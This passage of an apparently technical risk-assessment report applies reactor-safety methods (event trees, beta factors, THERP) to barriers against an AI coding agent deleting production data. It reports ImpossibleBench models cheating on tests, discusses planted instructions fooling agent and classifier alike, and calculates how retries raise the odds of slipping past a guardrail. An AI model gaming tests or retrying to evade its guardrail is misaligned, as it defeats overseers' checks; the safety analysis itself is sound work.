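The analyst should likewise make a reviewer's miss rate at an approval prompt depend on conditions, such as how many prompts the person has already answered. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) did this for the barriers in a simulated self-driving car. In its model, the emergency brake becomes less likely to work as rain gets heavier and doesn't work at all if the radar has failed. Across 600 simulated runs, the risk estimates correlated strongly with collisions.

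To measure the miss rate under its own conditions, the company could repeat the tester study with its developers during their usual work, in sessions of the usual length. It would occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that runs nothing if approved. If developers approved 50 out of 60, the miss rate would be 83%, with an interval from 72% to 91%. Even this wide interval would rule out the assumption that a person will catch nearly everything. The developers should know about the tests, although they may then read prompts more carefully. If they do, the company would have to keep testing for the measured rate to remain valid.

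## Allowing for barriers that fail together

A company that knows how often its guardrail and its reviewers each miss a dangerous command might multiply the two rates to estimate how often both will miss. This only works if reviewers are as likely to catch the commands the guardrail missed as they are to catch the rest. In Anthropic's tester study, the testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands overall, but 95% of those that the classifier had also missed.

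### When multiplying is valid

Each failure probability in the event-tree formula assumes that the earlier barriers have already failed. Multiplying two separately measured failure rates is therefore valid only if the first barrier's failure doesn't change the probability that the second fails. Suppose a guardrail and a reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous commands. Multiplying the rates gives a 1% chance that both miss a dangerous command. But if the reviewer misses half of the commands that get past the guardrail, the true figure is 5%.

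*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) discusses layers of protection analysis, a simplified method from the process industry that multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each layer. The layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating event. Where they aren't, Jahanian recommends fault trees, adding that event trees also require independence. That is true when the branches use separately measured rates, but an analyst can avoid the problem by using conditional probabilities instead.

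It is easy to overlook that the initiating event can itself cause a barrier to fail. A planted instruction that leads an agent to delete records might also lead the classifier to approve the deletion, if both read it. Auto mode's classifier doesn't see the results of the agent's earlier commands, so an instruction hidden in a file can't reach it by that route. But the same restriction made it hard for the classifier to determine whose files the agent was about to remove. Giving two barriers different information can make them less likely to fail together while making one of them more likely to fail on its own.

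Barriers can be dependent for different reasons. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables two or more of them. One barrier's failure can also cause another's, as when a faulty guardrail sends every command to the reviewers and they stop reading. Or two barriers may be likely to miss the same cases, such as a deletion that looks like a routine clean-up. The arithmetic is the same for all three, but the remedies differ. Moving a backup to another provider would help against an outage, but not against a command that looks harmless to everyone.

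### A fire and a flood

In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The flame ignited the foam seal around them. The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables. Unit 1 had several emergency cooling systems, but their power and control cables ran close together, and the fire disabled all of the systems even though most of their pumps had nothing wrong with them. The operators kept the core under water with other pumps, and the fuel was undamaged. An analyst who had multiplied the failure rates of the emergency pumps would have estimated almost no chance of losing them all.

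In March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as intended. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. The water stopped most of the generators and, at some of the reactors, disabled the backup batteries too. A few generators stayed dry but were useless because the water had ruined the switchgear connecting them to the reactors. The fuel in three reactors melted.

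In the earlier reactor tree, the generators failed to supply power with probability 0.002. That figure might be right for an ordinary loss of grid power, but after a flood like this one the probability is close to 1. An analyst who knows about the flood can build a separate tree for it.

Aircraft engineers look for such causes deliberately. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015), which describes a software tool for this work, calls common-cause analysis a necessary step that safety standards often require. Its example is debris from a burst engine, which can hit several parts of the aircraft. The tool's user lists the faults the debris could cause and specifies whether they happen at once or one after another. The PocketOS deletion was the same kind of event, because it removed both a database and the backups stored beside it.

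### The beta factor

If analysts know about a shared cause, they can model it explicitly, as with the bad fuel in the generator fault tree. Jahanian does this for a fire in a road tunnel, where fire suppression, smoke extraction and evacuation rely on some of the same equipment. He records which subsystems each function needs and works out the consequences for every combination of working and failed subsystems. With ten subsystems, there are 1,024 combinations.

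This leaves the shared causes that nobody has listed. For these, analysts often use the beta factor, a single number that represents the share of a barrier's failures that also disable its partner. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the idea to Fleming and notes that it is still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. If each of two barriers fails with probability q, and a fraction β of those failures comes from a shared cause, then:

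**P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²**

The first term is the chance that the shared cause occurs, and the second is the chance that both barriers fail separately. Suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time and a tenth of its failures have a shared cause. The first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, or 1 in 925, compared with 1 in 10,000 for independent barriers. The shared cause accounts for more than nine-tenths of the total.

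| Share of failures with a shared cause (β) | Chance that two 1% barriers both fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 5% | 1 in 1,694 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 20% | 1 in 484 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |

According to *Per-State Signatures*, β is usually around 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment and higher when the components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. An analyst can get a more specific figure from a scoring sheet, such as the one in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a paper on digital reactor controls. The analyst grades eight categories from A to E. Each grade is worth a set number of points, and dividing the total by 51,000 gives β. All As, the worst result, give a β of 0.3, and all Es give 0.001.

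In the model, a third barrier of the same kind would add little. If the shared cause disables all three, the chance that they all fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 925 for two. Halving β while keeping two barriers would reduce the chance that both fail to about 1 in 1,700.

Assuming that a shared cause disables every barrier in the group can be too pessimistic. The alpha-factor model instead estimates the fraction of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains that this separates a component's total failure rate, which analysts usually know a lot about, from the common-cause fractions, which they usually know very little about. Analysts of AI agents are in a similar position, because published tests report miss rates for one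 barrier at a time.

A β of 10% may not suit an agent's barriers, because the typical values come from similar pieces of equipment doing the same job. A database permission, a classifier and a tired developer have little in common, which should make them less likely to fail together. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014) says that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them. A guardrail and a reviewer who both read the same misleading command may still share far more than a tenth of their failures.

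Keeping a barrier separate from the system it protects can also help. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a safety system for the ATLAS detector at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, that can shut down equipment without relying on the routine controls. The equivalent for an agent would be a guardrail that runs outside the agent's environment, where the agent can't change the guardrail's settings.

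### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even without any information about shared causes, the separate failure rates limit how often two barriers can fail together:

**max(0, q₁ + q₂ − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(q₁, q₂)**

The upper limit holds because the two barriers can't fail together more often than the better one fails. The lower limit is above zero only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%, because some of the failures must then overlap. If two barriers each fail 1% of the time, the chance that both fail is between 0 and 1%, which is up to 100 times the 0.01% expected if they were independent. With more barriers, the upper limit is still the lowest of their failure rates.

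If the company could tolerate the risk even at the upper limit, it doesn't need to study the dependence. Dependence matters much more when both barriers are strong than when one is weak. Suppose a guardrail misses 17% of dangerous commands and reviewers miss 90%. Both would miss 15.3% of the commands if they failed independently, and 17% at the upper limit, so the analyst would lose little by assuming the worst.

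### What reviewers add to a guardrail

Anthropic's tester study is unusual because it recorded what a human tester and a classifier each decided about the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published how many commands each blocked in total, how many only the classifier blocked (800) and how many only the tester blocked (6). It did not publish the full table or the conditional percentages below. The rest of the table comes from subtraction, and the percentages are calculated from the counts.

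| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 commands, and testers approved 110 (94.8%) of them. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would therefore have cut the misses by 5%, from 116 to 110. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, we would expect the testers to catch 13.6% of the 116, or about 16 commands. The chance of their catching six or fewer would be less than 1%. That calculation treats the 1,053 trials as independent of one another, and Anthropic doesn't report how often commands were repeated.

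The most likely explanation is that some dangerous commands are harder than others for both people and classifiers to recognise. Fatigue is less likely, because the classifier's performance didn't decline over a session as the testers' did.

The dependence matters more for some questions than for others. An analyst who assumed independence would predict that about 100 of the 1,053 commands would get past both barriers, which is about a tenth below the actual number, 110. But the analyst would overestimate the benefit of adding human reviewers to the classifier by a factor of 2.6. The dependence hardly affects the case for adding the classifier to human review, because the classifier caught 800 of the 910 commands that testers approved, or 88%, close to its overall rate of 89%.

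The testers and the classifier judged the commands separately, but in a company's event tree the reviewer would come after the guardrail. A reviewer who knows the guardrail has allowed a command might read it less carefully. But a guardrail that handled the routine commands would also leave people with fewer prompts, and they might pay more attention to each. The 94.8% is therefore a provisional figure for P(review fails) after a guardrail. It is also based on only six catches, with a 95% interval of about 89% to 98%.

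A company could get a better figure by testing its developers on dangerous commands that its guardrail missed in earlier tests. A general set of dangerous commands would consist mostly of ones the guardrail would have stopped anyway.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

Reactor analysts faced the same problem with people. If one operator misreads a gauge, a colleague who checks the reading may make the same mistake. THERP, a human reliability method from the nuclear industry, defines five levels of dependence between the two people's errors. Each level has a formula that converts q, the probability that the second person would fail on their own, into the probability that they fail after the first person has failed.

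| Level | Formula | If q is 1% | If q is 86.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 1% | 86.4% |
| Low | (1 + 19q) / 20 | 6% | 87.1% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q) / 7 | 15% | 88.4% |
| High | (1 + q) / 2 | 50.5% | 93.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

All five formulas have the form q + d(1 − q), where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The first failure moves the second person's chance of failing a fraction d of the way from its usual value, q, to 1. At the high level (d = 1/2), even the most reliable checker fails about half the time after the first person has failed.

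The testers' 94.8% is closest to the high level, which would give 93.2%. It implies a d of about 0.62, with a range of roughly 0.2 to 0.8, and high is the only one of the five levels in that range. The match is rough because the formulas give similar answers when the second person usually fails anyway. An analyst shouldn't assume that d would be the same for careful reviewers with a miss rate of 10%. If it were, they would miss 66% of what the guardrail missed.

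THERP was also designed for linked human tasks. Its handbook, which the NRC commissioned, has guidelines for choosing a level of dependence based on factors such as how closely the tasks are related. The guidelines describe people working together in a control room, so they offer little help in judging how much a person and a language model have in common.

THERP's dependence levels are open to question. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park propose revising the equations to fit experimental results. Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, find that the levels don't consistently span the range of possible dependence. For instance, the gap between moderate (1/7) and high (1/2) is large. None of the levels allows for a first failure that makes the second less likely, as when a near miss puts everyone on alert. The tester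 counts are more useful than a level taken from THERP because they measure the dependence directly.

### When one model checks another

Some companies use one language model to check another, but the two may make the same mistakes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same concern about AI safety techniques. If every technique failed under the same conditions, combining them would provide no extra protection.

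Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how similar models' errors are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

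In the larger group of models, sharing a developer raised the agreement rate by only about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Using a classifier from another company would therefore probably remove only part of the overlap. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for who built them. If this continues, pairing a better agent with a better classifier will lead to fewer mistakes overall, but the classifier may find the agent's remaining mistakes harder to catch.

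These percentages can't go directly into an event tree, which requires the probability that the second model is wrong given that the first one is. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If a guardrail can only allow or block a command, two wrong verdicts on the same command always agree, so the agreement rate would be 100% even for independent models.

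*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measures how strongly different models' errors are correlated, which is closer to what the event tree requires. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made little difference. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human range also comes from earlier research, so the gap between models and humans may partly reflect differences in how hard the questions were.

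An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of about 12,000. Even if every model had been wrong 70% of the time, independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question on average. But on at least some questions, the models agreed because the test was flawed. Similarly, an analyst comparing two guardrails could overestimate how often they fail together if some of the test commands labelled dangerous were really harmless.

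Anthropic's tests of auto mode give more direct evidence on whether an agent and its guardrail, both Anthropic models, fail together. When the classifier wrongly treated an action as authorised, the agent had presumably made the same misjudgement in issuing the command. The classifier also missed a larger share of real agent mistakes than of the commands written for the tester study. Shared errors would produce such a gap, but it could easily be chance.

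The analyst can include this dependence by measuring the guardrail's miss rate on commands the agent attempted. Those commands reflect the agent's particular mistakes, so that rate is the conditional probability to use in the tree. Commands written by a person or an unrelated model may be easier for the guardrail to catch.

Shared errors can also distort the estimate of propensity. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A company that uses a related model to grade its agent's test runs could undercount harmful attempts for the same reason, so a person should check a sample of the runs graded as safe.

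### Two recent proposals for combining layers

Two proposals from 2026 combine several layers of protection into one probability, but they treat dependence between the layers very differently. The first, released in June, estimates the chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It uses a bow-tie diagram, which puts the accident in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For each of six threats, it multiplies a starting probability by the failure probabilities of two or three preventive barriers, then adds up the results. The median estimate is 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

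The assessment assumes that the barriers are independent without giving evidence, though it acknowledges that correlated failures could make the estimate too low. The assumption is hard to defend for some threats. For example, the barriers against an AI system that deceives its developers are training it to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques, and a system that deceived people well enough could defeat all three. Another threat is an AI that subverts its shutdown mechanisms. One barrier against it is a set of redundant kill switches, which are themselves shutdown mechanisms and so are not independent of the initiating event.

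Without the assumption that barriers fail independently, the total could be anywhere from 0 to about 38%, even with the assessment's own central values. At the upper end, the barriers against each threat would together be no better than the best one alone.

The 90% range is also narrow partly because the simulation drew every input separately, so high values for some tended to cancel low values for others. But experts who are too optimistic about one threat are probably too optimistic about the rest. When the assessment moved the starting probabilities of all six threats together from their lowest values to their highest, the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%. That range is about three times as wide as the published one, even though the calculation still assumed that the barriers were independent.

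The second proposal avoids assuming independence. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an agent needs three separate layers of checks because the information for each becomes available at a different time. Their example is a robot that visits residents in a care home. Before it sets off, the user layer checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules. The operational layer then checks whether conditions are suitable, for example whether a room is closed for a medical procedure. While the robot moves, the functional layer keeps it from hitting anyone.

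The robot is safe only if all three of these layers hold, so none can back up another. The company in the database example has backup barriers, and it loses records only if all of them fail. If failures tend to happen together, fewer of the robot's visits go wrong, but more of the company's commands cause harm. An analyst who put the failure rates of backup barriers into the robot's formulas would get a meaningless answer.

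Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 that the three layers hold. However the layers depend on one another, the robot is safe with probability at least 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2, or 0.77. If the layers were independent, the probability would be 0.787. Bensalem and colleagues get an exact figure by multiplying conditional probabilities, as in an event tree. If the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the later layers might hold with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96, and the robot would be safe with probability 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 0.857.

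They also give a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. In their example it comes to 0.830, but the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. The formula is really an upper bound because it doesn't subtract the probability that all three layers fail together, so a company that treated it as a guaranteed minimum would overstate its safety. The example is also inconsistent, since 0.826 and 0.857 are both meant to be exact values for the same robot. The assumed rate of joint failures implies that the operational layer holds 91.6% of the time when the user layer has held, but the product uses 94%.

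These slips don't affect the main argument that the conditional probabilities are the right ones to use. Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody can yet estimate them reliably for language-model agents. Each step of a run depends on earlier steps, which breaks the usual statistical assumptions, and several layers may use the same model. They suggest using different models in different layers, or basing one layer on something other than a language model. Using different models still leaves some correlation, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer has to process the same plan.

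Anthropic's tester counts show that a company can estimate the dependence between two barriers with about a thousand trials, at least when the second barrier is as weak as the testers were. Dependence is harder to estimate in longer chains because each barrier leaves fewer cases for testing the next. If two independent barriers each miss 10% of dangerous commands, only about ten in a thousand will reach a third.

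## Carrying one assessment through to a decision

An analyst can now work the database example from start to finish. The company is larger, with one million agent sessions a year, and a person must approve every production deletion that its guardrail allows. Most of the inputs are invented, and only the guardrail and reviewer figures come from measurements.

| Step | Value | Origin of the value | Left per year |
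|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 a year | Invented | 1,000,000 |
| Session contains an opportunity | 1 in 500 | Invented | 2,000 |
| Agent attempts the deletion | 1% | Invented | 20 |
| Permissions fail | 100% | Assumed: the account may delete records | 20 |
| Guardrail misses the command | 11% | Anthropic's tester study | 2.2 |
| Reviewer approves the command | 94.8% | Same study, commands the guardrail missed | 2.1 |
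| Backups fail | 5% | Invented | 0.10 |

If reviewers' mistakes were independent of the guardrail's, 1.9 deletions a year would get past both instead of 2.1. If commands ran as soon as the guardrail allowed them, with no reviewer, 2.2 a year would get through.

Before rounding, the expected number of permanent losses is 0.104 a year, or about one a decade. The chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.104), or 9.9%, and over five years it is 41%. The company should also expect about two outages a year in which the records are deleted and then restored.

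### If a blocked agent tries again

The table counts one try per session, but an agent that the guardrail has blocked may try again. If the guardrail has an independent 11% chance of missing each try, the chance that at least one of three tries gets through is 1 − 0.89³ = 29.5%. That would raise the expected losses to 0.28 a year and the chance of at least one in a year to 24%. If the guardrail always gives the same result for a given session's deletion, the chance of getting through stays at 11% however many times the agent tries.

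The true figure could easily lie between these. Suppose that in 8% of the sessions the guardrail would miss the deletion every time, because of how the user phrased the request, and that in the other 92% it has a 3.3% chance of missing each try. Its overall miss rate on a single try is still 11%, but the chance that it misses at least one of three tries is about 17%.

There is some reason to expect auto mode's classifier to be consistent across repeated attempts. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had authorised, and if the classifier judges a request correctly once, it will probably do so again unless the agent switches to a different kind of command.

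Agents may be fairly consistent too. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the benchmark that models can pass only by cheating, let models submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests. This raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Ten independent chances at 33% each would have raised it to 98%, so whether a model cheated seems to have depended much more on the model and the task than on the number of tries.

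A limit on refusals restricts how many times an agent can try, but the chance that one try gets through can still be high. Auto mode's limit is twenty refusals in a session, and with a miss rate of 11%, at least one of twenty independent tries would get through 90% of the time. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable guardrail. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate agent that approves or denies actions reaching outside the restricted area where Codex works. According to OpenAI, it interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. If its miss rate were also 11%, at least one of ten independent tries would get through 69% of the time.

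The analyst can use the company's logs to distinguish these cases if the logs record what happens after a refusal. The analyst takes every session in which the guardrail blocked a deletion and the agent tried again, and calculates the miss rate on the next try. A rate near 11% would suggest independent misses. A rate near zero would mean that the guardrail treats all of a session's deletions alike. In the mixed example, the rate would be 3.3%. A rate well above 11% would suggest that agents are switching to commands the guardrail is more likely to miss.

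If the guardrail blocked 26 such retries in a row, the analyst could reject a miss rate of 11% with 95% confidence. The guardrail blocks only about 18 deletions a year, so collecting 26 retries would take well over a year. The company could learn part of the answer sooner by resubmitting each blocked command to the guardrail several times on a copy of the system and counting how often the verdict changes.

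This requires a row in the log for every try, including blocked ones. Bouke proposes a standard record that gives the try's number within the run, the outcome, and whether a harmful action took effect. It also records whether the task was possible within the agent's limits, whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software let it. Another field shows whether the agent knew how many tries it had. An agent that knows this may behave differently as it runs out of tries, so a rate measured with a limit of three tries may not hold with a limit of twenty. The company should add the text of each command and the guardrail's version.

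### Which barrier matters most

Reactor analysts rank the parts of a plant with "importance measures". Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, defined two that remain in common use. Risk reduction worth measures how much the risk would fall if a part never failed, and helps analysts choose what to improve. Risk achievement worth measures how much the risk would rise without the part, and helps them choose what to maintain most carefully. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, give both as ratios:

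**risk reduction worth = current risk / risk if the barrier never fails**

**risk achievement worth = risk if the barrier always fails / current risk**

| Barrier | Losses a year if it never fails | Risk reduction worth | Losses a year if it always fails | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0 | Infinite | 0.10 | 1 |
| Guardrail | 0 | Infinite | 0.86 | 8.3 |
| Human review | 0 | Infinite | 0.11 | 1.05 |
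| Backups | 0 | Infinite | 2.1 | 20 |

Risk reduction worth can't rank these barriers. The tree has only one path to a permanent loss, so making any one barrier on it perfect would reduce the losses to zero.

Risk achievement worth does separate them. The company depends most on its backups, and then on its guardrail, which scores 8.3. Dividing 1 by the guardrail's 11% miss rate would give 9.1, but that assumes the reviewers' miss rate would stay at 94.8%. Without the guardrail, the reviewers would see all 20 deletions, including the obvious ones, and would miss 86.4%. Permissions score 1 because they currently stop nothing, but this score doesn't measure how much they could help.

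Risk reduction worth becomes more useful once the tree has a second path. Suppose one of the 20 attempts takes a form that neither the guardrail nor the reviewers check. The expected losses rise to 0.149 a year. A perfect guardrail would still leave 0.05 a year, so its risk reduction worth is 3.0, and the reviewers' is the same. The backups protect against both paths, so perfect backups would still prevent every permanent loss.

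The score of 3.0 for human review also has little to do with what is achievable. It assumes perfect reviewers, and nobody knows how to get there from reviewers who miss 95% of these commands. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes other problems. Analysts usually score one item at a time, although a decision may affect several. For example, two backup copies could each look dispensable because the other exists. The scores also depend on what the assessment covers, and analysts choose the cut-off for a "high" score somewhat arbitrarily.

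The committee thought it better, where possible, to calculate how each option would change the risk itself. A company with a tree this small can easily do that.

### Comparing possible changes

Bouke sorts controls by the part of the calculation they mainly affect. Training and instructions mostly change what the agent attempts and how readily it stops, while permissions and credentials mostly change whether an attempt succeeds. Along a single path, halving any factor halves the losses. The company therefore needs to know which factor it can reduce the most, what that would cost, and how to verify the reduction.

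The next table shows the tree recalculated for six changes, one at a time. The assumed effects are illustrative, though three draw on published figures.

| Change | Assumed effect | Permanent losses a year | Outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.104 | 2.0 |
| Remove the production credential where sessions don't need it | Opportunities fall by 90% | 0.010 | 0.2 |
| Test and repair the backups | Failure rate falls from 5% to 1% | 0.021 | 2.1 |
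| Retrain the agent | Propensity falls from 1% to 0.5% | 0.052 | 1.0 |
| Improve the guardrail | Miss rate falls from 11% to 6.4% | 0.061 | 1.2 |
| Give the agent a way to stop | Attempts fall from 20 to 11.7 | 0.061 | 1.2 |
| Hold fewer, more careful reviews | Reviewers' miss rate falls from 94.8% to 66% | 0.073 | 1.4 |

**Removing the credential** ranks highest because many sessions that can reach a production database may have no need to. The company can check this in its own settings, without testing the model. The analyst should count the change only once, either as fewer opportunities or as better permissions. Removing the credential may also prevent some useful work. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored that performance but left other ways to cheat.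 A database account that can read records but not delete them might be a similar compromise.

**Testing the backups** would prevent permanent losses but not outages. The company would need about 300 successful test restores in a row to show, by the rule of three, that the failure rate is below 1%. Automation could make that practical. Each test should begin after a realistic delay and confirm that the agent's credential can't also delete the backups.

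**Retraining the agent** is harder to verify. The company would need about 4,700 independent test opportunities for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in propensity from 1% to 0.5% at the usual level of statistical significance.

**Improving the guardrail** by the assumed amount would cut its miss rate by the same proportion as the fall from 12% to 7% in Anthropic's work with Apollo Research. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to synthetic attacks, not real traffic. The commands that a better guardrail still missed might be harder for reviewers to recognise, which would reduce the gain.

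**Fewer, more careful reviews** would help less than one might hope. The reviewers in the table are already assumed to be attentive, missing only 10% of dangerous commands overall but 66% of those that get past the guardrail, given the testers' degree of overlap. The case for careful review would be much stronger if the company had no guardrail.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

The figure for a stop option comes from the part of *ImpossibleBench* that uses real software tasks. The instructions already told the models to stop if they found a flawed test, yet GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks. Zhong and colleagues then let models flag a task for human help, which ended the run immediately. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Adding the option also slightly reduced performance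 on ordinary tasks.

For the database, the table assumes that half of the 20 attempts come from agents that can't finish their task, and that a stop option would cut those attempts to a sixth, as it did for GPT-5. The other half come from misread or planted instructions and stay the same. This estimate is optimistic, because cheating on a test differs from deleting customer records and another model might respond as weakly as Claude Opus 4.1 did.

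It isn't clear why the option worked. GPT-5 may have been just as inclined to cheat but stopped before doing so. Or the option may have made it less inclined to cheat, perhaps because the instruction to report errors led it to look for them. Wording alone can have a large effect. On a set of simpler programming tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%.

Bouke's model of repeated tries shows why the explanation matters. Suppose for illustration that a run allows ten tries and that the chances stay constant. Without any stopping, an overall cheating rate of 54% implies a 7.5% chance of cheating on each try. Two quite different changes would bring the overall rate down to 9%:

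- The agent keeps its 7.5% chance of cheating but also has a 76% chance of stopping on each try.
- The agent never stops, but its chance of cheating on each try falls to 0.94%.

If the company later raised the limit to 100 tries, the overall rate would stay at 9% for the agent that stops and rise to 61% for the one that doesn't. The benchmark didn't record flagging as a separate outcome, so, as Bouke points out, its results can't show how much each explanation contributes.

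A stop option could therefore change the propensity, the number of tries and the chance of stopping. It could also change the reviewers' miss rate, because answering frequent requests for help might leave them less attention for approvals. An analyst who treated the fall from 54% to 9% as a change in propensity, and also reduced the number of tries, would count some of the benefit twice. A safer approach is to test the agent with the option in place and remeasure all the affected inputs.

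The software also has to carry out the agent's request. In one incident that Bouke reviews, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times.

### Putting a range on the result

The estimate of 0.104 losses a year looks more precise than it is. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident that the number of opportunities is within a factor of 1.5 of its estimate, the guardrail's miss rate within a factor of 2, and the propensity and the backup failure rate each within a factor of 3. The reviewers' miss rate is so close to 100% that its uncertainty barely matters.

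If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a ratio scale, the analyst can combine the factors by squaring their logarithms, adding them, and taking the square root:

√[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 3)²] = 1.75, and e^1.75 = 5.75

The result is therefore uncertain by a factor of 5.75 in either direction, which gives a 90% range of 0.018 to 0.60 losses a year. Over that range, the chance of at least one loss in a year runs from 2% to 45%. High values pull the average up, so if 0.104 is the median, the mean is about 0.18. A company setting money aside for losses should use the mean.

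The width of the range also depends on whether the errors in the four inputs are independent. If one optimistic assumption lay behind all four, their errors would multiply to a full factor of 27, and the range would run from 0.004 to 2.8.

The analyst can decide which input to study further by using what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls uncertainty importance, which is the result's sensitivity to an input multiplied by that input's standard deviation. Along a single path, this measure is highest for the inputs with the largest relative uncertainty. Here those are the propensity and the backup failure rate, which together account for about four-fifths of the variance on the ratio scale.

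### Reaching a decision

A company should decide how much risk it will accept before it sees the result, so that the result doesn't influence the decision. Suppose it will tolerate one permanent loss in 50 years, or 0.02 a year. The current estimate is five times that limit, and nearly all of the estimate's range is above it.

Removing unneeded credentials would lower the estimate to 0.010, but the top of the range would still be 0.060. Better backups alone would leave the estimate at 0.021, just over the limit. Both changes together would lower it to 0.0021, and even the top of the range, 0.012, would be acceptable. These figures assume that the changes don't interfere with each other and that both work as well as the values in the table imply. The range doesn't include uncertainty about these assumptions.

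The case for making both changes holds even if the guardrail and the reviewers stop nothing. The company would then expect one permanent loss a year now and 0.02 a year after both changes, which just meets the limit. The analyst doesn't need to settle whether the guardrail misses 11% or 70% of dangerous commands, or whether repeated tries are independent. The decision does depend on the propensity and on whether the company can remove nine in ten opportunities.

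### What the assessor should hand over

The company should get the tree itself, with written definitions of the end state, an opportunity and an attempt, so that someone else could count them the same way. The Bureau of Reclamation advises building a tree from the start so that analysts can use it to compare ways of reducing the risk. Here that means keeping a separate branch for permissions, even though they currently stop nothing.

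Each number needs a source and a date. For "Guardrail miss rate, 11%", the assessor should add that the guardrail missed 116 of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands in a test by the company that makes it. The assessor also needs to label any invented or assumed value and name the measurement that would replace it.

The assessor should list the dependence assumptions separately, because they are easy to overlook in a row of multiplied figures. This assessment assumes that reviewers miss 94.8% of what the guardrail misses, that each session contains only one try, and that whatever deletes the database leaves the backups intact. The last assumption deserves the most attention, because a single credential with access to both the database and the backups would raise expected losses from 0.10 to 2.1 a year.

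The result should be a range, with the calculations that show which assumptions could change the decision. In reactor safety, ACRS likewise wanted the experts who classify a plant's equipment to receive sensitivity analyses and the results of alternative methods, and to know the limits of the method behind the scores.

Finally, the assessor should list the changes that would void the result. A new model changes the propensity, and possibly how often its mistakes get past the guardrail. A new version of the guardrail needs a new miss rate and a new measurement of its overlap with the reviewers. The company should also reopen the assessment if developers connect the agent to another system, if the software that summarises long sessions starts dropping the agent's rules, or if somebody moves the backups. More sessions would only increase the expected losses in proportion, unless the extra approval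 prompts make the reviewers less careful.

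## Checking assessments against accidents and incidents

The company in the database example forecast 0.104 permanent losses a year. Five years without a loss would hardly test that forecast, because the chance of such a run is 59% if the forecast is right and still 21% if the true rate is three times higher. Reactor analysts have had fifty years and several accidents to check their forecasts against, and they still disagree about the result.

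### Reactor melts, predicted and observed

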